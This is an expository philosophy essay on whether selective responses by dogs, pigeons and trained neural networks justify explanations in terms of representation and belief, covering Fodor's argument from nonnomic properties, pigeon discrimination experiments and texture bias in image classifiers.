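# From selective response to belief: when behaviour calls for intentional explanation, in animals and in trained machines

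## Two ways to explain a response

Philosophers and psychologists explain behaviour in two different vocabularies. One comes from biology and engineering and refers to cells, circuits, signals and forces. The other is the everyday vocabulary of wants and beliefs, as when we say that a man goes to the shop because he wants milk and thinks the shop sells it. Almost everyone is happy to use both for adult humans. It is much less clear whether the everyday vocabulary fits animals, or computer systems that acquire their behaviour by training, and what evidence would show that it does. One family of arguments appeals to behaviour. Some animals and machines respond to features of the world that no simple physical detector picks out, and according to these arguments, only a system that represents those features and has beliefs about them could do that.

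### The dog at the door

A dog is lying in a kitchen. Somebody outside takes out a bunch of keys, and the dog gets up and goes to the front door. Why does the dog do this?

One answer is that the keys knock together, the vibration travels through the air to the dog's eardrum, and hair cells in the inner ear turn the movement into electrical signals. The auditory nerve carries these signals to the brain. Activity spreads through networks of neurons whose connections earlier experience has altered, motor neurons fire, the leg muscles contract in a certain order, and the dog walks. Nobody can yet describe the intermediate steps in detail, but this is clearly a mechanistic explanation. It explains the behaviour by parts, their causal interactions and their organisation, without mention of belief, desire or content (what a mental state represents as being so). In the broad sense given in the Stanford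 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, any account of what a whole does in terms of the activities and organisation of its components is mechanistic.

"This dog always goes to the door when keys jingle" states a regularity without explaining how the jingle makes the dog walk, so it falls short of a mechanistic explanation. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use intervention to distinguish the two. Someone who knows the mechanism knows which part to alter to change the result. For instance, if the dog's auditory nerve is blocked, it should stay where it is.

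The other answer is that the dog expects its owner to come in and wants to greet her. This is an intentional explanation, which explains behaviour by what a system represents, believes and wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes intentional states as mental states directed at or about something, so "intentional" is a technical term here and does not mean "on purpose". Unlike the contraction of a thigh muscle, the dog's expectation is about something, namely its owner.

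An explanation of this second sort must meet two conditions. Bill Brewer, in *Mental Causation*, assumes that when we explain a person's action by a belief or desire, the action must depend causally on that state, and the state must also make the action intelligible as a rational thing to do. "Reason" may be a grand word for what moves a dog, but going to the door is sensible for a dog that expects its owner there and wants to greet her, and the list of nerves and muscles leaves this out.

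### Representation, belief and desire

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour accordingly. Because it can be wrong, it involves more than cause and effect. Suppose the dog hears the neighbour take out her keys, goes to the door and waits, and nobody comes. If some state in its brain stood for the owner's arrival, that state was mistaken, and the mistake explains why the dog is waiting for someone who is three streets away. The dog's eardrum made no mistake, since it only moved as the air pushed it.

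In the minimal sense common among philosophers, belief is the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) and Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) give nearly the same definition. A belief in this sense needs no active reflection and implies no doubt. Most people, for example, believe that they have heads. A more demanding definition is useful for deciding whether a dog or a machine has beliefs: a belief is a state of taking something to be true that responds to evidence and combines with goals and other beliefs to produce action. If the dog believes that its owner is arriving, the belief should come from evidence of her arrival, fade as the door stays shut, and lead to different acts when the dog has different aims. Some philosophers, most notably Donald Davidson, have denied that a creature without language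 can have beliefs, so for now "the dog believes" is part of a proposed explanation, not a finding about dogs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, a woman with a stutter would count as desiring to stutter, simply because she is disposed to act in ways that produce stuttering. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to judgments of goodness, to the direction of attention or to learning from reward. The action-based theory is the natural one to use where behaviour is the evidence. Another advantage, which Pettit (1998) brings out in *Desire*, is that it characterises desire by the job it does alongside belief rather than by any particular feeling.

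Beliefs and desires also fail in different ways. If the owner is not at the door, the dog's belief that she is there is false, while its desire to greet her is only unsatisfied.

A belief therefore predicts behaviour only together with a desire, and usually with other beliefs too. If a dog believes its owner is at the front door and wants to greet her, it will go to the door. If it has the same belief but wants to avoid a scolding for chewing a cushion, it may hide under the table. If it wants to greet her but believes she is coming in at the back, it will go to the back instead.

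In a standard example, someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and does not want to get wet. In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm used this point to object to philosophers who hoped to define each belief by the outward behaviour that goes with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, the objection is that such a definition either gets some people wrong, such as those who like getting wet, or has to mention other beliefs and desires, which it was meant to eliminate.

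One trip to the door does not show what the dog believes, because a dog that took the noise for a burglar and wanted to drive him off might have made the same trip. An observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together, and has to watch the animal in many situations before one combination fits its behaviour clearly better than the others.

### What the dispute is about

Both explanations can be true of the same event. Accepting the intentional explanation doesn't require finding a gap in the causal chain from keys to paws and putting an expectation there. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, one of the strongest defenders of intentional explanation, was also a physicalist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* reports his view that every event a psychologist describes also has some description in physics.

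So the question is whether someone who had only the complete mechanistic explanation of the dog's responses would lack anything that the intentional explanation supplies. This is different from asking which of the two explanations is correct.

For a single trip to the door the answer is probably no. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, defends the use of intentional explanation for animals, starting from the idea that "a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants". Yet he concedes that each fact so explained, taken separately, also has a deeper and wider-ranging explanation that is preferable, other things being equal. If the mechanistic account leaves something out, then, it has to be something that shows up across many responses and not in any one of them. (Whether the dog, or a machine, has conscious experience is a separate question, and nothing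 in the argument depends on the answer.)

People who defend talk of beliefs and desires often fail to distinguish three claims: that such talk is convenient, that it is indispensable, and that it is literally true.

Describing a thing as having beliefs and desires can be convenient without being true. One can speak of a thermostat as "wanting" the room warmer, "thinking" that closing its switch will make it so, and closing the switch for that reason. This description predicts what the thermostat will do, but Bennett thinks it is false because one simple mechanism accounts for all of the behaviour. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, gets much of its appeal from this kind of convenience. Paul Churchland and other eliminativists accept that such descriptions are convenient even for humans, but deny that they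 are true. They expect science to abandon the concept of belief as it abandoned phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. We might still keep the word in conversation, much as we still speak of the sun going down.

The claim that intentional talk is indispensable is stronger, and it can mean two things. We might need such talk now because nobody has worked out what goes on inside the dog. Or anyone might need it, even a future physiologist with a complete wiring diagram of the animal and unlimited time to study it. Only the second claim bears on the question above, which supposes that the mechanistic explanation is complete.

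Even if the physiologist could not explain the dog's behaviour without appealing to beliefs and desires, we would need a further principle to conclude that the dog really has them. The principle is that when the best explanation of something requires a certain kind of state, we have good reason to think such states exist. Many people reason this way about electrons. Instrumentalists, who value a theory for its usefulness and do not take its posits literally, reject this reasoning. On an intermediate view, beliefs are real in the way the equator is real. There is no line on the ground, but someone who says a country lies on the equator still states a truth about where it is. It is also possible that dogs literally have beliefs, but that a good enough physiologist might still be able to explain everything they do without mentioning them.

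### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from selective response to belief goes like this.

1. The system responds selectively to a certain property. That is, its behaviour differs reliably according to whether a stimulus has the property, when other properties vary. And the property (containing a person, say, or being a shirt) is one that no simple physical detector picks out.
2. No adequate mechanistic explanation covers these responses.
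3. Therefore the system represents the property. It has an internal state that stands for the property, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour accordingly.
4. Therefore the system has beliefs about which things have the property, and acts on those beliefs together with its desires.
5. Therefore a trained machine that responds likewise has representations and beliefs too.

As described so far, the dog's response to the keys gives little reason for an intentional explanation, since jingling metal has a characteristic sound that an inexpensive circuit might well be able to react to. The case becomes interesting if the dog also goes to the door at the owner's footsteps and the noise of her car, but stays put for the neighbour's keys. The sounds that bring it to the door are all signs of the owner's arrival, and being such a sign is not a property of the sound itself. Fodor's own example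 was a crumpled shirt. We can respond to a thing's being a crumpled shirt, though no law of nature is about crumpled shirts as such.

The argument depends heavily on what "adequate" means in step 2. Bennett lists three ways one might try to justify intentional explanations, and each gives the word a different sense. The first is that no mechanistic explanation exists, because some animal movements have no physical explanation. Bennett attributes this view to Cartesians and finds it the least credible of the three. The second is that a mechanistic explanation exists but nobody knows it, so we talk of beliefs for want of anything better. He writes that it would be "a sad day for belief and desire" if that were the best one could do. The third is that each response has its own mechanistic explanation but no single one covers them all, so explaining them mechanism by mechanism leaves out what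 the responses have in common. Step 2 is easiest to establish in the second sense, but that sense supports the weakest conclusion.

Representation does not guarantee belief, either. Fodor was sure that a mature psychology would refer to states that are about things and cause behaviour, but he was much less sure that these states would be beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that what distinguishes one belief from another is "so vague and pragmatic" that the category may not suit an empirical science. One can consistently accept step 3 and go no further.

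Saying that the machine "responds likewise" could mean that its outward behaviour matches the animal's, or that its inner workings match as well. A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief helps show where people disagree. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution, steps out of a spacecraft and settles into American life as a tax lawyer and football fan. Many would readily say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, though they know almost nothing about what is in his head. Anyone who finds this natural, and thinks the pattern of behaviour is what fundamentally matters, will find it fairly easy to attribute beliefs to machines too. Someone who thinks belief requires the right sort of internal representations will want to examine the machine's inner workings first.

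### How a trained machine comes to respond

Looking inside is difficult because of how engineers make these machines. Most of them are artificial neural networks: large arrangements of simple units in layers, in which each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a further number (a weight), adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total. The weights start out random and the outputs start out worthless. A training program then feeds the network an example, perhaps a photograph with the label "shirt", and computes an error E, which measures how far the output was from the right one. Calculus supplies, for each weight w, the rate ∂E/∂w at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error,

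new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and it repeats this over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, which is a network that produces text, the examples are stretches of writing and the task is to predict the next word or piece of a word; developers usually add further training afterwards to shape how the model answers people. At no point does anybody write down a rule for recognising a shirt. Such a network is a learned system: training or experience produced its way of responding, and no designer wrote it.

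It is also, for the most part, opaque, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough to explain its behaviour from them. The developers can inspect every weight, and could even, as Millière and Buckner point out, write out a whole language model as one gigantic mathematical function. But a list of billions of multiplications does not explain why the network gave this answer to this question, just as a list of every molecule in the dog would not explain why it went to the door. The weights come without labels, and a feature that matters to the output may be spread over a great many of them. Millière and Buckner also warn against the common argument that a language model only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next word, and that this settles the question of what it represents. They call this the "Re-description Fallacy", because it redescribes what the network does without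 identifying the mechanism by which the network does it.

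## How to find out which property a system responds to

The argument from selective response to belief begins with the claim that a system responds to a certain property, such as being a shirt. Suppose a network answers "shirt" to a thousand photographs of shirts and "not shirt" to a thousand photographs of other things. The shirts may all share another property that the other things lack, such as having buttons, hanging from something, or appearing against a white background. The network would give the same answers if it were responding to that property instead. We need to rule out such alternatives before we can conclude that the network is responding to shirts.

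### The shoe and the Da Vinci

Philosophers and psychologists faced this problem long before anyone trained a network to recognise clothes. The psychologist James Gibson held that perception is direct, meaning that we "pick up" unchanging properties of the world from the light around us, without memory, inference or any other mental processing. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, objected that the theory is empty unless Gibson restricts which properties we can pick up. Anything that people correctly perceive to be a shoe has the property of being a shoe, so we can always "explain" how they perceive it by saying that they pick up that property. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this the trivialization problem.

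Their other example is Bernard Berenson, an art expert who was very good at telling by looking whether a painting was an authentic Da Vinci. One possible explanation is that he detected the property of having been painted by Da Vinci, which all genuine Da Vincis and no other paintings have, but an explanation of this form is available for any feat of recognition.

Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledge that Chomsky (1959) had made essentially the same objection to behaviourism in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*. Skinner wanted to explain speech by the stimuli that control it. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", then on his account subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person might equally have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, was hanging too low, or reminded her of a camping trip. For each remark, Skinner could name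 another property of the painting as the stimulus. If we look at a red chair and say "red", the stimulus is redness, and if we say "chair", it is chairness. "Properties are free for the asking", as Chomsky put it, and we can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response. Behaviourists have not accepted his verdict on Skinner. Palmer (2006), in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, accuses Chomsky of seriously misunderstanding the place of Skinner's work in science, but the logical point doesn't depend on whether Chomsky read Skinner fairly.

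Both opponents could reply by limiting the properties they appeal to. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, Skinner requires the controlling stimulus to be physically specifiable, at least in principle. This requirement means his theory could be false, and they agree with Chomsky that it is, because behaviour depends on the organism's mental states as well as on what reaches its senses.

Gibson rejects the physical limit, so Fodor and Pylyshyn look for another in his last book. He might say that we pick up only "ecological" properties, which describe an environment in terms that matter to the animals living in it, such as being cluttered, enclosed or edible. But the only test they find for whether a property is ecological is whether animals like us can perceive it, and being a shoe would pass that test. He might limit pickup to properties that figure in laws about light, a suggestion close to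 Fodor's later argument from properties that figure in no laws. This would exclude being a Da Vinci, but it would also exclude being edible, which Gibson insists we perceive directly. Or he might limit it to the properties that seem simply given when we look around us. But what seems given can depend on something we never notice. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite findings by the psychologist Eckhard Hess that how attractive a face looks depends partly on the size of its pupils, which an observer may be unaware of.

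Turvey, Shaw and colleagues focused their reply on the appeal to laws. They argued that if the light reaching the eye specifies edibility by law, then an animal can perceive edibility directly, and they took Fodor and Pylyshyn to have conceded this. That conditional claim leaves open whether any such laws exist.

Another remedy, which does not restrict the kinds of property, is to vary one property while holding the others fixed and see whether the response changes. Chomsky did not dispute that a rat in Skinner's box presses a bar in response to a light. The experimenter can turn the light on or off, leave the rest of the box alone, and see whether the rat presses. This test makes the claim informative, and it would do the same for a claim about responding to shoes if we could vary whether something is a shoe while holding its other properties fixed. The test deals with only half of the trivialization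 problem, since we may learn that Berenson responded to authorship without learning how. But we need to know what he responded to before it makes sense to ask how.

### Pulling two properties apart

Suppose we suspect that a system responds to property P, but a rival property, Q, went along with P during training. To test this, we find or make cases that have P without Q and cases that have Q without P, then see which property the response follows.

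In an invented example, an engineer trains a network on 1,000 photographs from a shop. Half show a shirt on a hanger, and half show a towel, a pair of trousers or some other item, folded, with no hanger. The network then gets 97% of new photographs from the same shop right. She cannot tell from this result whether it responds to shirts or to hangers, because both hypotheses predict the same answer for every photograph from this shop. A million more photographs from the shop would not help. She needs shirts without hangers and towels on hangers. So she photographs shirts and towels, each with and without a hanger, takes 100 photographs of each of the four combinations, and counts how often the network answers "shirt" for each.

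| "Shirt" answers per 100 photographs | On a hanger | No hanger |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 97 | 12 |
| Not a shirt | 91 | 3 |

The network is very accurate on shirts with hangers and other items without them, the two combinations that repeat the training conditions. The other two cells show that it responds mostly to hangers. Adding a hanger raises the rate of "shirt" answers by 97 − 12 = 85 points for shirts and by 91 − 3 = 88 points for other items, an average of 86.5. Being a shirt raises the rate by 97 − 91 = 6 points on a hanger and by 12 − 3 = 9 points off it, an average of 7.5.

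If the system had responded to shirts, the top row might have been 97 and 94, and the bottom row 6 and 3. Averages alone would hide a third possibility, that the system responds to the combination of the two properties, a shirt on a hanger, and to neither property alone. In that case the rows might have been 97 and 10, then 8 and 3, with a hanger raising the rate by 87 points for shirts and by only 5 for everything else.

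The low figure of 12 might still be due to creases, because a shirt taken off its hanger and dropped on a table is also crumpled. To find out, the engineer would have to photograph ironed shirts laid flat. Each experiment rules out only the rival properties that it separates from P, and someone has to think of those rivals first. Some properties always occur together, so no experiment can separate them. Every closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles, for example, so no drawing could show which of the two a pigeon was responding to.

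### Pigeons and photographs

The best-known experiments of this kind used pigeons. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that they had trained pigeons to peck a key only when they saw a picture with people in it. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) later wrote that the birds learned this quickly and well, and that other researchers had repeated the result. The birds also responded correctly to pictures they had not seen before.

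New pictures are essential because a pigeon with a good memory can score highly by learning each training picture separately. In *The role of item- and category-specific information*, Aust and Huber (2001) applied the distinction between knowing the individual pictures and knowing what the category has in common to the people task. Success with new pictures suggests that the pigeon is responding to a property the pictures share, but it does not show that this property is the presence of people.

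Herrnstein and Loveland relied on variety to exclude rival properties. Their photographs showed natural scenes in which the setting, colours and other objects varied widely. The hope is that, with enough variety, every rival property will sometimes be present without a person and sometimes absent with one, so that nobody has to arrange these combinations deliberately. But nobody has checked which combinations the photographs include. Pictures of people might, for instance, contain more patches of a certain colour or more upright shapes of a certain width.

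Pigeons have since learned to sort pictures of flowers, cars, trees, chairs, cats and dogs, and they generally carry the skill over to new examples, according to Cook, Wright and Drachman's (2013) survey of earlier work. Herrnstein and Loveland suggested that their pigeons learned so easily because they already had the concept of a person and applied it to the photographs. But Dittrich and Adam (2010) warn that birds may not see photographs as we do, since their visual systems have evolved separately from ours for some 310 million years. Bovet and Vauclair (2000) point out that in any such experiment an animal can sort photographs correctly without understanding what they are photographs of. A pigeon could respond to something that all the pictures of people have in common without connecting it with the person who brings its food.

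### Monet, Picasso and a weighted sum

Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, chose a property that seems even less like anything a simple detector could find. The birds (eight, according to Rozdzenski's 2018 *Picasso, Monet And Pigeons*) learned to tell ten paintings by Monet from ten by Picasso. According to Vokey and Tangen, in *Learning an Artist's Style*, training continued until 90% of a bird's responses were to the right painter in two successive runs through the 20 pictures, which took between 6 and 22 runs.

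The researchers then ran controls. To test for colour, they showed the birds the same paintings in shades of grey. Picasso's edges tend to be sharper than Monet's, so they also blurred the pictures. The birds still told the paintings apart in both tests. Mirror images lowered their scores, and upside-down pictures lowered them more, but the birds could still tell the two painters apart. Finally, the birds responded as trained to Monets and Picassos they had not seen before, and tended to treat Cézanne like Monet and Braque like Picasso.

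The evidence that pigeons respond to artistic style is weaker than it looks, because each control removed only one cue. A bird that could use either colour or sharp edges would pass the grey test by relying on the edges and the blur test by relying on the colours. Ruling this out would require pictures that were both grey and blurred, or pictures whose colours matched one painter's work and whose edges matched the other's.

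Vokey and Tangen showed how little it takes to produce the whole pattern of results. They built simulated pigeons from a very simple model and trained them on one of the two sets of paintings that Watanabe and colleagues had used. For each trial the model received a random square of a painting, 100 pixels by 100, with three colour values per pixel, which makes a list x of 30,000 numbers. A standard statistical method extracted from 200 such views a set of patterns u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, ordered by how much of the variation among the views each accounts for. The model's score for a picture on pattern k is

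pₖ = uₖ · x,

which means multiplying each number in the pattern by the matching number in the picture and adding up the results. A second stage learned a weight w for each pattern and computed

y = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ,

answering with one painter's name when y was high and with the other's when it was low. Using about the first eight patterns gave most of the benefit. Since every pₖ is a weighted sum of pixel values, y is one too. The model contains nothing about brushwork, subject or composition beyond that sum.

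Like the birds, it nevertheless coped with grey, blurred, reversed and inverted pictures, and it sorted new paintings, putting Cézanne with Monet, Braque with Picasso, and Delacroix, who belongs to neither school, somewhere in between. This shows that the property controlling the pigeons' response could be one that a fairly simple device detects, though it doesn't prove that pigeons compute anything of the kind. The experiment therefore cannot establish the first step of the argument for belief. Watanabe's own later view supports this. Summarising the research in *Animal Aesthetics*, Watanabe (2018) says that pigeons discriminate paintings by local cues rather than global ones. *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2013) reports that bees can do the task as well. The researchers take this as evidence that bees have remarkable visual abilities, but it could also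 be a sign that the task is easier than it sounds.

### Pigeons and tumours

*Pigeons as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) describes what is probably the most careful of the pigeon experiments. Four pigeons looked at slides of human breast tissue on a touchscreen and pecked a blue or a yellow button, one for benign tissue and the other for malignant. A correct peck produced a food pellet. Each bird trained on 24 images at a given magnification, half of them malignant, and the experimenters kept another 24 for testing. Some birds trained on one set and some on the other, so that an unusually easy set of test images could not explain the result.

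At the lowest magnification, the birds went from 50% correct, the rate expected from guessing, to 85% in 15 days. After five days of practice with rotated and flipped versions, they saw the reserved images for the first time. They got 87% of the familiar images right and 85% of the new ones. The birds received food for the new images whichever button they pecked, so they could not learn the answers during the test.

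Malignant samples tended to be darker, with higher contrast, and the stain can give them a different overall colour, so the pigeons could have been responding to these properties rather than to malignancy. The researchers therefore converted the slides to a single purplish hue, evened out brightness and contrast as far as they could, and trained four other pigeons on them. These birds learned the training images well, but on new images they did significantly worse than the birds trained in full colour, though still well above chance. Colour and brightness evidently helped the first group to generalise, but something in the arrangement or texture of the cells was enough on its own for the birds to do better than chance.

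The birds' mistakes offer a clue about which property they responded to. The benign image that gave them the most trouble was packed with cells and, at low magnification, could be mistaken for a sheet of cancer. One of the difficult malignant images had unusually few cells, and duct-like structures resembling those in some benign samples. Crowding was a misleading sign of malignancy in these images, and the birds seem to have relied on it. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a few images that the researchers examined afterwards. A proper test would use many crowded benign samples and sparse malignant ones, chosen in advance.

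The researchers also gave four pigeons the task of telling malignant from benign masses in mammograms, which is hard even for radiologists. After 80 days of training, two birds reached about 80% on the training images and the other two about 60%. On the first day of testing, the four averaged 71% on familiar images and 50% on new ones. Over the next four days, their average on new images was 44%. They had memorised the pictures and learned nothing general about tumours. Someone who had seen only the training scores of the two best birds would have had good reason to think those birds had learned something general.

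### Cats with elephant skin

This kind of experiment is much easier with a trained image classifier than with an animal, because researchers can test the classifier on any number of strange pictures. The classic case concerns convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small arrays of weights all over an image to find local patterns and then combine the results through many layers. Many researchers thought that these networks recognised objects by building increasingly complex representations of their shapes. Others suspected that the networks relied mostly on surface texture. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, where things shaped like cats are also covered in cat fur.

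Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to produce pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, while the networks were strongly biased towards texture. Given a patch of elephant skin alone, a standard network called ResNet-50 answered "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. Given the elephant-skinned cat, it put 63.9% on "Indian elephant", 26.4% on "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% on "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

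They then repainted ImageNet in a variety of styles, so that texture no longer indicated what an object was but shape still did. A network of the same design, trained on these images, learned to use shape, so the texture bias did not come from the architecture alone. Either property would have worked on the original training images, and texture was apparently easier for the network to use. Retraining has a similar effect on pigeons. When Levenson and colleagues compressed their images to 4% of the original file size, the pigeons' accuracy fell from 94% to 73%, but it rose to 90% after 15 days of rewarded practice. Further training can therefore change which property controls a system's response.

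The elephant-skinned cat test has roughly the opposite limitation to the Monet experiment. When two cues conflict, the stronger one determines the answer, so we learn little about how much the weaker one matters. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for "cat" by the rule 0.4 × shape + 0.6 × texture, where each cue counts +1 if it indicates a cat, −1 if it indicates an elephant and 0 if it is missing. For the elephant-skinned cat the total is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the answer is "elephant", as it will be for every such picture. The network seems to ignore shape. But if we remove the texture and leave the outline, the total is +0.4 and the answer is "cat". We therefore have to remove cues to find out which ones a system can use, and set them against each other to find out which it relies on more.

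The 2018 result comes from one generation of networks trained on one set of photographs, so it can't be taken to describe image recognition by machines in general. Researchers now tend to treat shape bias as a quantity to measure and adjust. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026), for example, aims to strengthen it by altering the pooling step, in which a network keeps only the strongest signal from each neighbourhood of the image.

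### A wrong answer to which question?

Suppose a classifier passes every separation test anyone can devise, so that its answers depend on whether an image shows a shirt and not on hangers, creases, buttons or backgrounds. We would then know that it responds selectively to shirts, but would we also know that it represents them?

Knowing which property a system responds to doesn't settle whether the system represents that property. A vending machine accepts a coin if the coin has the right diameter, thickness and weight, and an experimenter could easily establish that it responds to these properties by testing it with metal discs. But a slot and a balance are enough to sort coins this way, so the machine's selectivity alone gives us no reason to say that anything inside it stands for coins, or even for weight.

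The difficulty is clearest when we look for mistaken representations, because whether a system has made a mistake depends on what it represents. When the machine accepts a worthless disc of the right size and weight, it has made a mistake if one of its states stands for "genuine coin", but not if that state stands only for "right size and weight". Levenson and colleagues scored a peck at the malignant button as an error when the tissue was benign, because their standard was the pathologist's diagnosis. But if crowded cells control the pigeon's response, a bird that pecks "malignant" at a crowded benign slide is responding to the crowding as it always does.

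Fodor and Pylyshyn raise the same problem for Gibson. Someone who takes a poisonous mushroom to be edible can't have picked up its edibility, because it has none. If he instead picked up its apparent edibility, he made no mistake, because it did look edible. Their solution is that he wrongly inferred from its appearance that it was edible. This requires an internal state that stands for being edible even when the mushroom is not. Separation tests identify the property that a response follows. To call the pigeon's peck a mistake about cancer, we would also need some reason to think that a state in the bird stands for cancer even though its pecking follows the crowding of cells, and response rates can't provide that reason.

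## Fodor's argument from properties that figure in no laws

We could not tell from response rates alone whether a state in the pigeon stands for cancer. Fodor thought that for some properties the response is enough. In a 1986 paper, *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations*, he argued that if a creature responds selectively to a property that figures in no law of nature, it must represent that property, because nothing else could connect the property with its behaviour. Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, reconstructs the argument in detail and rejects it.

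### From people to paper clips

Fodor held a representational theory of mind, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as the view that thinking is computation over mental representations. *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (Silvers, 1989) describes a long-standing objection that this theory gives us no principled place to stop attributing representations. We explain a man's ironing by what he represents, and then explain his dog's wait at the door in the same way. If we go on to say that a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims away from bright light towards dimmer light, represents the light as something to avoid, it is hard to see why we should refuse representations to a paper clip.

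Fodor wanted to distinguish people from paramecia, thermostats and paper clips. He argued that the latter respond only to properties that figure in laws, while people also respond to properties that don't.

### Properties with and without laws

In 1981, Fodor and Pylyshyn used two generalisations to explain which properties figure in laws. "All mammals have hearts" and "all mammals are born before 1982" both fitted every mammal observed by then. Observing many mammals with hearts is a reason to expect that the next one will have a heart, but observing many mammals born before 1982 was no reason to expect that births would stop at the end of the year. Having a heart, unlike being born before 1982, is the kind of property that laws are about.

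The idea goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked why we project some predicates, but not others, from examined cases to new ones. He invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet nobody concludes that the remaining emeralds are blue. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a property projectible if it appears in laws. In 1986 Fodor called such properties "nomic", from the Greek for law, and properties that appear in no law "nonnomic".

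A thing can fall under many laws and still have nonnomic properties. Suppose that gold is my grandmother's favourite metal. The laws about gold hold of it because it is gold, and they would still hold if she came to prefer silver. So being her favourite metal is nonnomic, even though the same lumps of metal are both gold and her favourite. Similarly, a left shoe dropped from a window falls according to law because it has mass, not because it is a left shoe.

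According to Fodor, being a crumpled shirt is also a nonnomic property. Crumpled shirts can be linen, silk or polyester, and they vary in colour and in where the folds fall. Each has its own physical and chemical properties, which determine its effects on other things.

### The argument

Fred sees a crumpled shirt on a chair and irons it. Fodor's argument about him has seven steps.

1. Fred responds selectively to the thing's being a crumpled shirt.
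2. Being a crumpled shirt is nonnomic. So no law runs directly from a thing's being a crumpled shirt to Fred's ironing, or to any state of his brain.
3. The senses start with transducers, devices that turn a physical property into an internal signal by law and without inference. Transducers can detect only nomic properties.
4. So the transducers in Fred's eyes detect other properties of the scene, such as the intensity and wavelength of the light from the chair.
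5. To get from those properties to the shirt, Fred has to infer that the thing is a crumpled shirt. The conclusion of this inference is a representation.
6. A law can connect that representation with what Fred does, given his other psychological states.
7. A paramecium responds only to nomic properties, such as the intensity of light. Laws connect these with its movements directly, so it needs no representations.

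Step 3 follows from what "transducer" means. If somebody built a device that gave a certain signal when and only when a crumpled shirt was nearby, crumpled shirts and the signal would be lawfully connected. As Campbell notes, being a crumpled shirt would then be nomic after all.

Step 6 explains how Fodor thinks a representation helps. "Anyone who sees a crumpled shirt will iron it" cannot be a law, because it is about crumpled shirts. "Anyone who thinks he sees a crumpled shirt, and wants it smooth, will try to iron it" might be one, because it is about a psychological state. The second generalisation also covers the case where Fred fetches the iron for what turns out to be a pillowcase. On Fodor's account, the property of being a crumpled shirt has two roles. The thing on the chair has the property, which makes Fred's perception true, and Fred represents the thing as having it, which affects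 what he does. Fodor wrote that responding to nonnomic properties was "the great evolutionary problem that mental representation was invented to solve".

The first six steps are meant to show that whatever responds to nonnomic properties has representations. To deny representations to the paramecium in step 7, Fodor also needs the converse, that whatever has representations responds to nonnomic properties. Campbell finds no passage in which Fodor states the converse, but attributes it to him because Fodor's verdict on paramecia and thermostats depends on it. Fodor also claimed that everything a paramecium does is lawfully related to what it detects, which he admitted was an empirical speculation.

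Zenon Pylyshyn gave his own version of the argument in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). His examples of nonprojectible properties are being beautiful, being a sentence of English, and being a chair or a shoe. Campbell treats the two arguments as equivalent, but Pylyshyn starts from the fact that people can perceive physically identical stimuli in different ways, and physically very different stimuli in the same way. So no physical property of the stimulus, however complicated, is in general both necessary and sufficient for perceiving something as, say, a road accident. Yet how people behave depends systematically on whether they perceive one. Someone who thinks he has seen an accident will go for help, whether it involved two lorries or a child on a bicycle. Pylyshyn concludes that the regularities in behaviour hold over situations as the person interprets them, not as physics describes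 them.

### Cases on the wrong side of the line

Silvers finds Fodor's arguments for his line provocative, but thinks counterexamples leave them inconclusive. A counterexample could be a thing that has representations but responds only to nomic properties, or a thing that responds to a nonnomic property but has no representations. Candidates for both are easy to invent.

For the first kind, imagine a creature that responds only to temperature but keeps a record of where the warm places are. One night a warm rock cools, and in the morning the creature goes back and settles beside it. Temperature is clearly a nomic property, yet the creature seems to have a state that represents the rock as warm, is mistaken, and guides where the creature goes. Fodor could reply that it is responding to the rock's having been warm yesterday, which no transducer detects. But then any thermostat with a delay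 might also count as having representations. He would do better to give up the claim that responding to nonnomic properties is necessary for representation, and say only that it is sufficient. But then the fact that a paramecium responds only to nomic properties no longer shows that it lacks representations, and the argument no longer blocks the slide towards attributing them to paper clips.

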